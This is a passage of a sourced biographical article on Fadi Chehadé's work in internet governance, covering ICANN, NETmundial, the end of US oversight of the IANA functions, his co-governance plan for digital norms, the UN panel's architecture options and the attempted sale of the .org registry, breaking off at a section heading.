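# Fadi Chehadé on multistakeholder governance of digital technology and AI

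## Chehadé at ICANN, the end of US oversight and the NETmundial meeting

Fadi Chehadé, a Beirut-born information technology executive, ran the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates domain names and the internet's other unique identifiers, from 2012 to 2016. He had previously worked in business software, where he started several companies and was the first chief executive of RosettaNet, a coalition of technology firms, including Microsoft, IBM and Nokia, that wrote common standards for trading electronically. After ICANN he sat on a United Nations panel on digital cooperation and worked for Ethos Capital, the private equity company that tried to buy the .org registry. He argues for multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts write rules together. Since 2023 he has argued for governing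 artificial intelligence in the same way, and he bases much of his case for this approach on what happened at ICANN.

### What ICANN does

The domain name system translates the names people use on the internet into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other. When someone types a name ending in .org, their computer first uses the root zone, the master directory of top-level domains such as .org and .ru, to find the machines that keep the list of .org names. Those machines direct it to the ones that hold the records for that particular name, which return the numerical address. If a top-level domain is missing from the root zone, almost no one can reach it, whatever its operator does.

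ICANN performs the three IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. It manages the root zone, allocates large blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, and keeps the lists of protocol numbers, the codes that let software from different makers work together. It also makes policy for generic top-level domains, such as .com and .org, which belong to no country.

In a treaty body such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, states negotiate and vote, and everyone else can at most attend and advise. At ICANN, by contrast, registries, sellers of domain names, trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial users draft the policies for generic domains and send them to the board. Governments advise the board through a committee, and the board must consider their advice but may reject it. Of the 16 voting directors, a nominating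 committee picks eight, the supporting organisations pick six, and representatives of ordinary users pick one. The chief executive holds the remaining seat.

The US government had a special position because ICANN carried out the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. If a registry wanted its entry in the root zone changed, ICANN checked the request, NTIA authorised it, and the company Verisign edited the file. NTIA called its role "procedural", but other governments disliked that a single state held it. The contract also gave the US government leverage over ICANN, because NTIA could award the work to someone else.

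### The surveillance disclosures and the approach to Brazil

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on American mass surveillance. The agency had spied on the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and on the state oil company Petrobras. Rousseff condemned the spying before the UN General Assembly that September. The revelations made the US role as custodian of the root zone harder to defend, although the surveillance was unrelated to it.

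On 28 September 2013, ICANN's board authorised Chehadé to build a coalition with other organisations around internet cooperation, and it kept the resolution confidential (ICANN, *Board Activities and Meetings*, 2013). On 7 October, he and the heads of nine other technical bodies signed the Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation (W3C, 2013). These bodies included the five regional address registries, the Internet Society and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols. The signatories warned against national fragmentation of the internet and expressed concern about pervasive surveillance. They also called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments taking part on an equal footing.

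Two days later Rousseff met Chehadé in Brasília and announced that Brazil would host a world summit on internet governance, as AFP reported in *Brazil to host Internet governance summit next year* (2013). In the summit's *Closing Session* (NETmundial, 2014), Chehadé recalled that the communications minister, Paulo Bernardo, was unhappy with him at first, but the two kept talking and Bernardo eventually took him to the president. Rousseff also traced the idea of the meeting to her conversation with Chehadé in *Opening Speech at 2014 NETmundial* (2014).

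Chris Disspain, an ICANN director, explained the thinking behind the Brazil meeting to delegates at the Internet Governance Forum in Bali later that month. He said that the group of countries that had protected the multistakeholder model had weakened, and that ICANN had no alternative to offer governments that wanted control. Chehadé added that the meeting would set a framework for finding solutions rather than look for the solutions themselves, according to CircleID's *ICANN Explains "Brazil Meeting" Initiative* (2013).

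Many people inside ICANN were angry. In CircleID's *‘Rethinking ICANN’ is Not a One-Man Job* (2013), Steve DelBianco, an officer of ICANN's business constituency, asked where Chehadé had got the authority. DelBianco recalled no community discussion of the Montevideo text and found no record of a board vote. He also thought the alliance with Brazil was a mistake, because Brazil had campaigned for years with Russia, India and China to move ICANN's powers to the UN and the ITU. He defended the US contract because ICANN had to earn it again every few years, which he believed was all that kept ICANN from abandoning its written commitments to the people it served.

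In Buenos Aires in November, Chehadé told the council that makes policy for generic domains that the board had approved his moves in a resolution it had not yet published. Corwin, in *ICANN Internet Governance Initiatives Sanctioned by Secret September Board Resolution*, reports him as saying "I'm tired of being defensive", and that he had "de-calcified and energized the process" and would step back from its centre. The board's chairman, Steve Crocker, said the directors had held the resolution back to play down ICANN's role while Chehadé sought allies. Chehadé therefore had a mandate that predated the Montevideo Statement, but it was a loose one. The directors had approved a coalition and asked to see any longer-term plan, and the published resolution contains nothing about Brazil or the US contract. The board's approval also does not answer the complaint that nobody had asked the community.

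Not everyone shared it. ALAC, the committee that represents ordinary internet users in ICANN, congratulated Chehadé on the summit and on Montevideo.

The same mandate led to a panel of prominent people chaired by Toomas Ilves, then president of Estonia. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, was vice-chair, and CircleID's *High Level Panel Formed on the Future of Internet Governance* (2013) lists Chehadé as a member. ICANN's board described the panel as an expanded version of one of ICANN's own strategy panels, in a resolution quoted in Gauthier's *Possible approaches to solving "problem no. 1"* (2014). The panel's May 2014 report set out a distributed form of governance, in which groups with the relevant knowledge and interests would form around each issue, work out a response and pass it to whoever could carry it out, with no central body in charge of every internet problem. Chehadé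 kept this design in his later proposals.

### NETmundial, April 2014

The summit, by then called NETmundial, met in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) organised it with 1net, a coalition that had grown out of the Montevideo group. CGI.br, which has government and non-government members, oversees Brazil's domain names. ICANN helped pay for the event, and Chehadé was one of four co-chairs, representing the technical community. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016), a study for the Association for Progressive Communications, gives the fullest account of how the participants arrived at a text.

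The drafting took about ten weeks. The organisers collected 188 written contributions between 14 February and 8 March. An executive committee drawn from all the stakeholder groups turned them into a draft, keeping points that many contributors had raised and that seemed likely to win general agreement, but it did not publish these criteria. The public then had a week to comment on the draft paragraph by paragraph, and 280 people left 1,370 comments. The committee had one day to review them. Brown and colleagues count 1,229 participants at the meeting, from 97 countries, while NETmundial's organisers (2014) give 1,480, including people who took part remotely.

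The hall had four microphones, one each for civil society, business, governments with international organisations, and the technical and academic communities. The chairs called on speakers from each in rotation for two minutes apiece, and gave remote participants a turn in every round. Government delegates queued like everybody else. In the evening, small groups rewrote the text on a screen in front of observers, who could watch but not intervene. In *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, Ermert (2014) reports that Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer who has long taken part in internet governance, saw industry lobbyists dictate language in these groups. But Malcolm also thought NETmundial had disproved the Trans-Pacific Partnership negotiators' claim that nobody could bargain over contentious text in public.

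The last stage was less open to outside influence. A high-level committee of ministers and stakeholder representatives reviewed the text before the closing session, and some members obtained changes. The US government had a passage on mass surveillance removed. France changed the paragraph on the liability of intermediaries, companies such as hosting providers that carry other people's content. ICANN secured weaker wording on whether to separate the IANA functions structurally from its policy-making. This was the question that affected ICANN most, and ICANN was also a funder of the meeting, with its chief executive among the co-chairs.

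The NETmundial statement (2014) is non-binding and has two parts, a set of principles and a roadmap. The principles begin with human rights, online as well as offline, and include a call to review surveillance practices against human rights law. The participants also agreed that internet governance should be multistakeholder, open, accountable and "distributed". The roadmap contains proposals to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's discussion forum, with steadier funding and a mandate longer than five years. By then the US government had announced that it meant to give up its role in the IANA functions, and the participants asked that the debate on what should replace it extend "beyond the ICANN community". They left two of the hardest questions for later, net neutrality (the rule that networks treat all traffic alike) and what "equal footing" between governments and everyone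 else means.

The chair, Virgílio Almeida, proposed adoption by acclamation, and the hall stood and applauded, but several participants then objected. Russia's delegate complained that a committee chosen on unknown principles had ignored Russian proposals and changed the rules along the way, and said Russia would not consider implementing such documents. India's representative did not want to block the text but had no mandate to endorse it without consultations at home. Cuba objected that the text did not mention the UN Charter and wanted the whole discussion held in the United Nations. Niels ten Oever, speaking for a number of civil society groups, regretted that the text left out net neutrality and was mild on surveillance. The US delegation, by contrast, congratulated Brazil in NTIA's *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial* (2014).

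Chehadé told the dissenters from the podium that he knew the process was new to them and that "we need you with us". The reply was friendly but did not address the substance of Russia's complaint that a small group had made the important decisions. His own community had made a similar complaint in Buenos Aires. The meeting did show that more than a thousand people from every sector could produce an agreed text in public within a few months, which many had thought impossible. They managed it partly by postponing the issues that divided them, and the text did not require anyone to act.

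### The NETmundial Initiative

Chehadé wanted a permanent successor to the NETmundial meeting. On 6 November 2014, ICANN, CGI.br and the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual business meeting in Davos, launched the NETmundial Initiative. It described itself as a platform for "bottom-up, collaborative solutions" (NETmundial Initiative, 2014). A 25-member coordination council was to steer it.

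Ten days later the Internet Society (2014) refused to join or endorse that council. Its chief executive had signed the Montevideo Statement a year earlier and its board had endorsed the results of the São Paulo meeting, so this was a break between allies. The trustees held that no single global platform could coordinate all internet issues, and that the process of forming the Initiative did not look open, accountable or bottom-up. They also wanted everyone to concentrate on replacing the US contract. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic analysts, called the scheme top-down and too ambitious, and said it gave privileged access to a small circle close to its founders. A reader's comment beneath the article corrected one error, pointing out that the organisers had agreed to let civil society groups nominate their own candidates. Even so, the CSCG, which coordinates those groups,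 reported serious misgivings. Many of its constituents saw the World Economic Forum's involvement as an attempt by economic and political elites to secure a central role.

The three founders had promised support only until 30 June 2016, and in February of that year the council was already looking for new backers, according to ITRealms' *Communique NETmundial Initiative* (2016). The Initiative did not become the permanent platform Chehadé had hoped for, but the original meeting's format was used again in April 2024, when participants from the same range of groups met in São Paulo. They adopted another non-binding statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), with guidelines for running multistakeholder processes.

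### How the US contract ended

American policy had treated the contract as temporary since 1998, when the Commerce Department committed itself to private leadership of the domain name system. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would let go. It asked ICANN to convene the interested parties and have them write a plan, which needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model;
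- maintain the security, stability and resiliency of the domain name system;
- meet the needs of those who use the IANA services;
- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA added that it would not accept any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. As reasons for ending its oversight, it cited ICANN's growing maturity and growing international support for the multistakeholder model. It did not mention Snowden.

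A coordination group of 30 people from the communities then asked each of the three groups of IANA customers for a proposal. The protocol engineers were largely content with their existing agreements with ICANN. The regional address registries asked for a contract with service standards and the right to switch to another provider. The names community had the hardest task because it had no organisation of its own outside ICANN. It proposed moving the IANA work into a separate subsidiary, now called Public Technical Identifiers, with a committee of customers to monitor it and a procedure for separating it from ICANN if it failed. In effect, the names community took up the separation question that ICANN had softened in São Paulo.

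A second group worked in parallel on how to hold ICANN's board accountable without the contract. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, had raised the problem immediately. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quotes his warning that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and would need countervailing forces. DelBianco's argument about re-earning the contract reflected a similar concern. The group responded by writing new powers into ICANN's bylaws. Acting together, the communities can now reject a budget or a bylaw change and remove directors, and an independent panel can rule on whether ICANN has broken its own rules.

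The work was unfinished when the contract was originally due to expire on 30 September 2015, so NTIA extended the contract by a year. On 10 March 2016, at a meeting in Marrakech, ICANN's board sent both packages to NTIA. Chehadé left ICANN that month. In June, NTIA found that the plan met its conditions. Opponents in Congress tried to stop it and four states sued, but both efforts failed, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

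Chehadé played a limited part in the transition. He made ending US oversight an open aim of ICANN, recruited allies for it and ran the organisation that convened the talks. The communities wrote the plan. The US government set the conditions, kept a veto to the end and made the final decision, following a policy that predated his tenure by 14 years. In ICANN's letter to three US senators (2016), he predicted that the transition would demonstrate to governments everywhere that "the multistakeholder model works". The model did work in this case, but the job was narrow and technical, its customers were known, and the US government could refuse a bad result.

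It is less certain whether the new restraints hold. ICANN's bylaws require periodic reviews of its accountability. According to *ICANN Is Broken*, a 2025 opinion piece on CircleID, the fourth review has been overdue since December 2023, and the board has twice voted to postpone it.

### The World Internet Conference and the departure

While ICANN was finishing the plan, Chehadé gave the transition's opponents an argument. In December 2015 the organisers of China's state-run World Internet Conference in Wuzhen announced that he would co-chair their high-level advisory committee. On 4 February 2016 Senators Ted Cruz, James Lankford and Michael Lee wrote to him that they were "surprised and dismayed". Their letter was headed *ICANN CEO Should Not Support Chinese Internet Censorship*.

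He replied on 19 February that he had attended the conference for ICANN because someone had to argue there for a single open internet, and that attending did not mean he agreed with every view expressed. The committee post, he wrote, was personal and would begin after he left ICANN, with a first meeting later in 2016. He would receive travel costs but no pay, and would serve alongside executives from Microsoft and Nokia. He also listed his other plans, including advising ABRY Partners, a Boston private equity firm. The Daily Signal's *Internet Governance CEO Under Fire for Role in Chinese Conference* reports that he told a questioner the senators' letter came from "somebody who's really worried about politics".

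Cruz answered with a report of 17 December 2015 from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which said the committee had already held its first meeting in Wuzhen, with Chehadé and Jack Ma of Alibaba as co-chairs. The two accounts of that meeting conflict. CircleID's *ICANN CEO Fadi Chehade Is Misleading the US Senate* (2016) reports the exchange. The senators were still asking for full answers in the spring, according to internetnews.me (2016). Chehadé had accepted the post while he was still ICANN's chief executive, when ICANN was asking Congress to trust it without a US contract.

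Government representatives disputed how Chehadé's parting letter portrayed their views, The Register (2016) reported, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, objected to his suggestion that ICANN should help shape the debate on intellectual property. The coalition's members feared that ICANN would drift into policing online content.

### Why ICANN's decisions bind

That fear makes sense only because ICANN can enforce what it decides. Its power comes from the root zone, the directory of top-level domains, rather than from a treaty or statute. Any network operator could load a different directory, but two competing directories could send the same name to two different places. Practically all operators therefore use the one that ICANN coordinates. A company that wants to run a generic top-level domain needs an entry in that directory, and it signs a contract with ICANN to get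 and keep one.

The contract obliges the registry to follow policies that ICANN's community adopts, including some adopted after the signing, and to sell names only through retailers that ICANN has accredited. A registry that breaks the terms can lose the domain to another operator. Intellectual Property Watch's *Is ICANN Policymaking Around Its Bottom Up Multistakeholder Process* (2013) reports that ICANN's board sought an option in 2013 to change these contracts by a two-thirds vote of its own members, and that large registries protested that it was reopening a settled matter at the last minute. They fought over the clause because they could not easily walk away from the contracts. Most operators of country domains such as .ru have no comparable contract, and ICANN's policies have much less force with them.

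The participants in São Paulo had no directory or contracts, so they had nothing to withhold from Russia when its delegate announced that the country would not implement their principles.

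## The co-governance plan and the UN panel on digital cooperation

ICANN has no authority over most of what people do online. In January 2019, Chehadé and Nora Abusitta, a senior vice president at ICANN during his time there, published a plan to extend ICANN's way of working to the rest of the digital economy. The plan, which they called co-governance, built on the Ilves panel's idea of separate groups forming around separate issues.

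### Three layers and six principles

In *Digital Norms*, Chehadé and Abusitta (2019) divide the digital world into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of more than 70,000 networks, which connect over 25 billion devices. The logical layer contains unique identifiers, such as domain names and IP addresses. The economic and societal layer covers everything people and machines do over the connection. Chehadé and Abusitta think experts from government, business and civil society have built working institutions for the two lower layers, but the economic and societal layer lacks them.

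They blame all three sectors. Governments cannot keep up, and many still think in terms of old telecoms policy. Companies run platforms across borders while denying responsibility for the effects. Citizens have lost trust and do not know how to be heard in processes "dominated by companies, governments, or their proxies". They also reject the belief, common among the internet's pioneers, that everything online should stay open and need no one's permission.

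The upper layer does have institutions, including courts, competition authorities and data protection regulators. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018. The paper is more convincing when it complains that these bodies' authority stops at national or regional borders, while the services they regulate operate across them.

Six principles are meant to guide the new system:

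- polycentricity: many specialised centres, loosely coordinated;
- subsidiarity: handling each issue at the most local level possible;
- resiliency: a balance of power between sectors, with no control from the top;
- openness: transparent processes, few barriers to entry and a public benefit;
- inclusivity: accountable and democratic representation of all stakeholders;
- innovation: quick responses to technical change.

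Chehadé and Abusitta write that the two lower layers have run on these principles for decades. ICANN only partly fits that description, because its power comes from controlling a single root zone, which one government oversaw until 2016.

### How a digital norm would come about

The system would produce voluntary rules called digital norms. Each norm would include a specification, operating procedures, implementation guidelines and incentives, a way to verify compliance, a maintenance procedure and a process for resolving disputes.

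Norm Design Networks would write the norms, and any group of stakeholders could start one. The founders would first classify the issue and choose the most local level at which a norm would work, whether national, regional or transnational. They would then decide what type of network they needed and what it should deliver, and recruit the experts. A core group, preferably of no more than a dozen part-time volunteers, would elect a chair and draft the norm. A wider circle of participants could see all the work and comment on it during set periods. Most networks would finish in under 12 months and regroup only if a norm needed updating.

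Because such groups are short-lived, Chehadé and Abusitta propose that lasting "Network Platforms" host them. These are trusted institutions such as foundations, think tanks and universities. A platform would consult its community to find issues, help recruit experts, supply resources and promote the finished norm, but it would have no say over a network's content or membership. Chehadé and Abusitta give as examples the World Economic Forum and the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on norms for data, online content and domain names.

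There could be any number of networks and platforms, but only one Network of Networks. It would keep a map of issues and norms to prevent duplication, find money for networks, provide shared software, link research institutes and set common values, for which the authors suggest the NETmundial principles. A body with the map and the money could easily start giving orders, so they propose safeguards. The platforms could take turns running it for a year each or divide its tasks among themselves. The platforms, the networks' own communities or both could also oversee it. These measures would limit the power of the Network of Networks, but do much less to limit the power of the platforms that host networks. The authors don't say how to decide which institutions count as trusted or how to remove a platform that interferes.

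Nobody in this structure could enforce a norm. Chehadé and Abusitta separate the design of norms from their implementation, enforcement and adjudication so that the networks can work at "Internet-speed". A body with coercive powers would need a legal basis wherever it acted, and states would want to negotiate every clause. A network that only publishes proposals avoids this and can start without any government giving up authority. If voluntary adoption falls short, existing authorities can turn the norm into regulation or law.

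### The device safety protocol

Chehadé and Abusitta could cite one finished norm from their own plan, the Industrial Internet of Things Safety and Security Protocol. In late 2017 the World Economic Forum became the first Network Platform. After consulting its stakeholders, it formed a pilot network on industrial connected devices, the sensors and controllers that companies attach to machinery, power grids and other equipment. An attacker who takes over such a device can cause physical harm. The Forum published the experts' protocol in April 2018, well within the 12-month limit. Chehadé sat on the advisory board of the Forum's Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which ran the project.

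The protocol follows the recipe for a digital norm quite closely. The Forum's summary, reproduced in Polity's *Industrial Internet of Things* (2018), describes security measures that testers can verify by attempting break-ins and checking configuration and compliance. Insurers would provide the incentive by tying the sale and price of cyber insurance to minimum security standards, so a company with poorly protected devices would pay more or get no cover. The World Economic Forum's *Global Action Needed to Curb New Risks From Smart Tech Spending Boom* (2019) compares this with the lower premiums that led millions of businesses and consumers to install fire and security systems.

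It is much less clear that anyone adopted the protocol. In that statement, a year after publication, the Forum said that more than 24 companies, governments, organisations and universities had helped to design it, and that implementation and testing were starting in aviation and electricity. But the Forum named no company that used the protocol and no insurer that priced cover by it, and it was still recruiting organisations for pilots. In 2023 the Forum published a survey of 271 experts on connected devices. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum issues ‘State of the Connected World 2023’ report* lists a lack of regulation and of implementation of industry standards as one of the two main gaps the survey found. The survey covered connected devices in general, so it does not show what happened to this protocol, but it does show that poor implementation of standards was still a problem. The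 pilot is decent evidence that a small group can write a norm within months, but not that companies will follow it.

### The article with Slaughter

In March 2019 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Chehadé presented the plan to general readers in the Project Syndicate article *How to Govern a Digitally Networked World*. Slaughter, a scholar of international affairs, heads the think tank New America and formerly directed policy planning at the US State Department. They argued that governments should govern together with companies and civic groups, users should assert their rights and accept responsibilities, and businesses should answer to all their stakeholders, not just their shareholders.

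The article also names issues that networks might take on: facial-recognition data, the sharing of patients' health records with insurers, and hidden advertising aimed at children. These are harder cases than the device protocol because the people involved may want different things. Almost everyone wants to keep hackers out of the power grid, but an insurer may want records that a patient would rather keep private, and a dozen experts cannot remove that conflict through careful drafting.

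The coordinating body is stronger here too. In *Digital Norms*, stakeholders form networks themselves, whereas in the article a "central hub" activates the networks and ensures that they include the relevant experts. Slaughter and Chehadé still want the hub to push power outwards, but their list of principles omits polycentricity, perhaps only because the article is short. Even so, a hub that decides when a network starts and checks who is in it has considerable influence over the result.

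The working models they cite are ICANN, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree standards for banks. The Basel example helps their case in one respect, because the committee's standards have no legal force but its members write them into national rules. Those members are public authorities with the power to do so, however, whereas a network of companies, campaigners and officials would have to persuade somebody else to act.

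### Money, representation and compliance

Chehadé and Abusitta suggest that the Network of Networks should develop independent, "VC-like" sources of funding. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in the hope of owning part of a profitable business, but a freely available norm earns nothing, so its most likely funders are charities, governments and companies with an interest in its content. Unpaid expert work raises the same problem, because a large company can lend a specialist for months more easily than a small charity can. ICANN has less of this problem because its contracts bring in fees from domain name sales.

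The co-governance plan addresses representation through openness. Anyone relevant may take part, the wider circle sees everything, and the core must accept comments at set times. But the core does the drafting, and the plan does not specify who settles a dispute over the core's membership. Similar openness in São Paulo did not stop Russia from complaining about the committee that handled the final text.

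Compliance is the hardest problem. Chehadé and Abusitta rely on influence, moral pressure and economic incentives, which they think "may prove sufficient". The best precedent is the internet's own protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes them as voluntary standards, and manufacturers follow them because otherwise their equipment could not communicate with the rest of the network. RosettaNet's standards, from Chehadé's earlier career, had a similar appeal for companies that wanted to trade electronically. A company that ignores a norm on advertising to children suffers no such loss, and may earn more than competitors who comply. The insurance scheme for devices was meant to create such a loss, but it depended on insurers taking part. If these incentives fail, Chehadé and Abusitta fall back on legislation. A ready-made norm could save lawmakers time, but enforcement would be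 left to the governments whose slowness and limited reach prompted the plan.

### Chehadé's place on the UN panel

When *Digital Norms* appeared, Chehadé was already advising the UN on the same subject. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. It had 20 members, including its co-chairs, the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Chehadé and Vint Cerf were among the other 18, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. All served in a personal capacity. Chehadé was not part of the secretariat, which Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija led. Donors funded the secretariat, according to the terms of reference posted by the Internet Governance Forum.

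The panel met in person three times between September 2018 and April 2019 and received more than 100 written contributions, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. It delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, to Guterres on 10 June 2019. The members wrote that "no single vision emerged" for how to organise global cooperation, and they offered three options for further discussion, each with benefits and drawbacks.

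One of these was the distributed co-governance architecture, or COGOV. It closely resembles Chehadé's plan, as shown by the text of the options in EuroDIG's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*. COGOV has the same three parts, though Norm Design Networks became Digital Cooperation Networks and Network Platforms became Network Support Platforms, while the Network of Networks kept its name. The panel also separated design from enforcement, made norms voluntary and cited the same technical bodies as precedents. Some of the wording is identical. In both texts, platforms should not "interfere in the work product or composition" of the networks.

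The panel named no author for the option, so Chehadé's influence is an inference, though a strong one. He had been on the panel for six months when he published *Digital Norms*, and some of the paper's ideas may have come from the panel's discussions. But the World Economic Forum began trying out the basic design in late 2017, before the panel existed.

The panel also changed the plan. In its version, governments and intergovernmental organisations could create or support networks, which might work on forms of cooperation other than norms. The panel dropped the limit of a dozen core experts, the 12-month target and the venture-style funding. It also dropped rotating control of the centre and stated instead that the centre's decisions would not be binding. It added an annual forum and a voluntary group of peers to follow up on the forum's recommendations. It dealt more directly with representation,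 saying that COGOV would have to reach beyond the "relatively homogenous expert communities" that dominate some technical issues and make special efforts to include developing countries and marginalised groups.

### The two rival options

IGF Plus, one of the alternatives, would have strengthened the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which already had a UN mandate and 114 associated national, regional and youth forums. The Digital Commons Architecture drew on how states treat the sea and outer space as shared resources that need common stewardship.

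| | COGOV | IGF Plus | Digital Commons Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The networks used by internet technical bodies | The existing IGF | International rules for shared spaces |
| Who does the work | Self-forming networks, with platforms to support them | An advisory group, a cooperation accelerator, a policy incubator and a help desk | Project groups in tracks, each under a lead organisation |
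| Place of the UN | Light coordination and convening | Secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office | Small secretariat inside the UN |
| Result | Voluntary norms that authorities may turn into law | Policy proposals for governments and other decision-makers | Guidance drawn from practice, for use in other forums |

The policy incubator in IGF Plus overlaps considerably with COGOV. If someone reported a gap in regulation, the incubator would check whether existing rules could fill it. If they could not, it would assemble a group of interested parties to draft a proposal, which it would pass to governments or other decision-making bodies. It would then monitor how the adopted policies worked. The incubator resembles one of COGOV's Norm Design Networks, but it sits inside an institution that governments already recognise. Without such an institution, COGOV's networks would be freer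 to form and act but would have to earn recognition themselves.

In the Digital Commons Architecture, a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum would lead each track, for example on AI in health and agriculture. Participants would compare results and issue guidance at an annual meeting. The panel expected participants to learn more from repeated practice under this model, while COGOV gave a larger role to new expert networks. None of the panel's three proposed models had the power to make binding decisions.

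### What became of the options

The panel recommended that Guterres consult widely on the architecture, with the three options as a starting point. More than 100 states and organisations sent feedback on the report or volunteered for the follow-up, and in 2020 one of eight online roundtables dealt with the architecture. The IGF ran its own consultation, and its *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists replies from the British, German, Danish and Swiss governments and the Internet Society, among others. National and regional forums also conducted a survey, which covered all three options but focused on IGF Plus because, according to the IGF, the intended respondents had long experience of IGF-style processes. Unlike COGOV, IGF Plus therefore had an organised community behind it from the start.

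Guterres presented his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on 11 June 2020. Its main result for governance architecture was the IGF Leadership Panel, a new body for the existing forum, which he appointed in August 2022. Scoop's *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* lists ten appointed members, including Cerf, Ilves and the journalist Maria Ressa, and five who serve because of the office they hold. Gill was one of the five, as the Secretary-General's technology envoy, a post the High-level Panel had anticipated. Chehadé was not a member. The Leadership Panel promotes the IGF's discussions and highlights possible follow-up, but it does not write norms. The UN did not set up COGOV's Network of Networks.

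In December 2015 the General Assembly renewed the IGF's mandate for ten years. At its next review, in December 2025, it made the IGF a permanent UN forum. This went further than the NETmundial participants had asked for in 2014, but it did not give the IGF power to make binding decisions.

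## The attempted sale of the .org registry to Ethos Capital

In April 2020 ICANN used one of its registry contracts to stop the Internet Society from selling the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm that Chehadé was advising.

### What Ethos wanted to buy

The Public Interest Registry (PIR) keeps the master list of names ending in .org and charges retailers a yearly wholesale fee for each name. The Internet Society created PIR as a non-profit in 2002, after winning ICANN's competition to replace Verisign as the operator of .org. Anyone can register a .org name, but the domain is best known for its use by non-profits such as the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders. PIR had revenue of nearly $95 million in 2018 and gave more than $48 million to the Internet Society, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020).

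Non-profits care who runs PIR because it sets the wholesale fee and can suspend a name, which takes the holder's website and email offline. Moving to another domain is disruptive because supporters know the old address and existing links depend on it. The Register's *Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$ to private equity* (2019) puts the usual retail price at $10 to $15 a year and estimates that large organisations would pay dozens or hundreds of times more to keep their names. PIR manages more than 10.5 million names, so each extra dollar on the fee would bring in about $10.5 million a year if few customers left. A registry whose customers can't easily leave suits private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and loans and hope to profit from the income and a later resale.

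PIR's contract with ICANN capped increases in the fee until the end of June 2019, when ICANN renewed the contract for ten years and removed the cap. ICANN had received about 3,200 public comments, nearly all hostile. Its staff made the decision without a board vote because they wanted .org on the same standard contract as newer domains. National Public Radio, the YMCA and other non-profits called this "conformity for its own sake". The Internet Society replied that many in the community wanted ICANN to stop regulating prices. ICANN had begun to move older registries towards the standard contract while Chehadé was chief executive, but Domain Incite's *I attempt to answer ICA’s questions about the “terrible blunder” .org acquisition* leaves open whether he was directly involved.

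Namecheap, which sells domain names, used ICANN's own review procedure to challenge the removal of the .org price caps. The company said the panel found that ICANN had breached its bylaws (Murphy, 2023, *Namecheap says it won legal fight over .org price caps*). The ruling came three and a half years after the caps were removed.

### The agreement and Chehadé's part in it

On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society (2019) announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos. Digital Watch's *The .org controversy* gives the price as $1.135 billion. The Internet Society would receive an endowment of about $1 billion, and PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. The change of control needed ICANN's approval, which the contract did not allow ICANN to withhold unreasonably.

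The announcement named Erik Brooks as Ethos's founder and chief executive. Neither it nor Ethos's website mentioned Chehadé. The website listed only Brooks and Nora Abusitta-Ouri, Chehadé's co-author on *Digital Norms*, who had recently become the firm's chief purpose officer. She used that title when she defended the sale in Abusitta-Ouri (2020).

The same day, Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, found that the public registration record for EthosCapital.org listed Chehadé as its owner and gave a registration date of 7 May 2019. Within two weeks, PIR and Ethos published a page of questions and answers, which Neylon (2019) covered on 24 November in *PIR and Ethos Capital Answer Key Questions About ORG Sale*. DomainGang's *Dot .ORGy* quotes the page's statement that his consultancy, Chehadé & Company, "is an adviser to Ethos".

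Chehadé and Brooks already knew each other. After leaving ICANN, Chehadé became an adviser to ABRY Partners, where Brooks was then a managing partner. In 2018 ABRY bought Donuts, which runs many of the newer top-level domains. Donuts co-founder Jon Nevett then became PIR's chief executive. Another of Ethos's advisers, the lawyer Allen Grogan, had run contract compliance at ICANN.

The Register goes further and infers from the dates that the buyers counted on the caps being lifted and had detailed knowledge of ICANN's internal processes. Ethos became a Delaware company on 14 May 2019, one day after ICANN's staff published a summary of comments that pointed towards lifting the caps. But the proposal to lift them was already public, so the buyers did not need inside information to plan around it. Domain Incite reports that Ethos maintained it first approached the Internet Society in September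 2019, after the caps had gone. The domain record links Chehadé to the Ethos name six months before the announcement, but it does not show who thought of buying .org, or when.

In *Questions ICANN Should Ask PIR About the .ORG Sale* (2020), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked when Chehadé and Grogan had begun advising Ethos and what financial interest each had in the deal. These were reasonable questions about former ICANN officials whose client needed ICANN's consent. The US government had complained in October 2018 about ICANN staff leaving to work for the industry, and the head of NTIA had suggested "cooling off periods". A period of a year or two would not have affected Chehadé's work on .org, because he had left ICANN more than three years earlier.

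### The arguments over the sale

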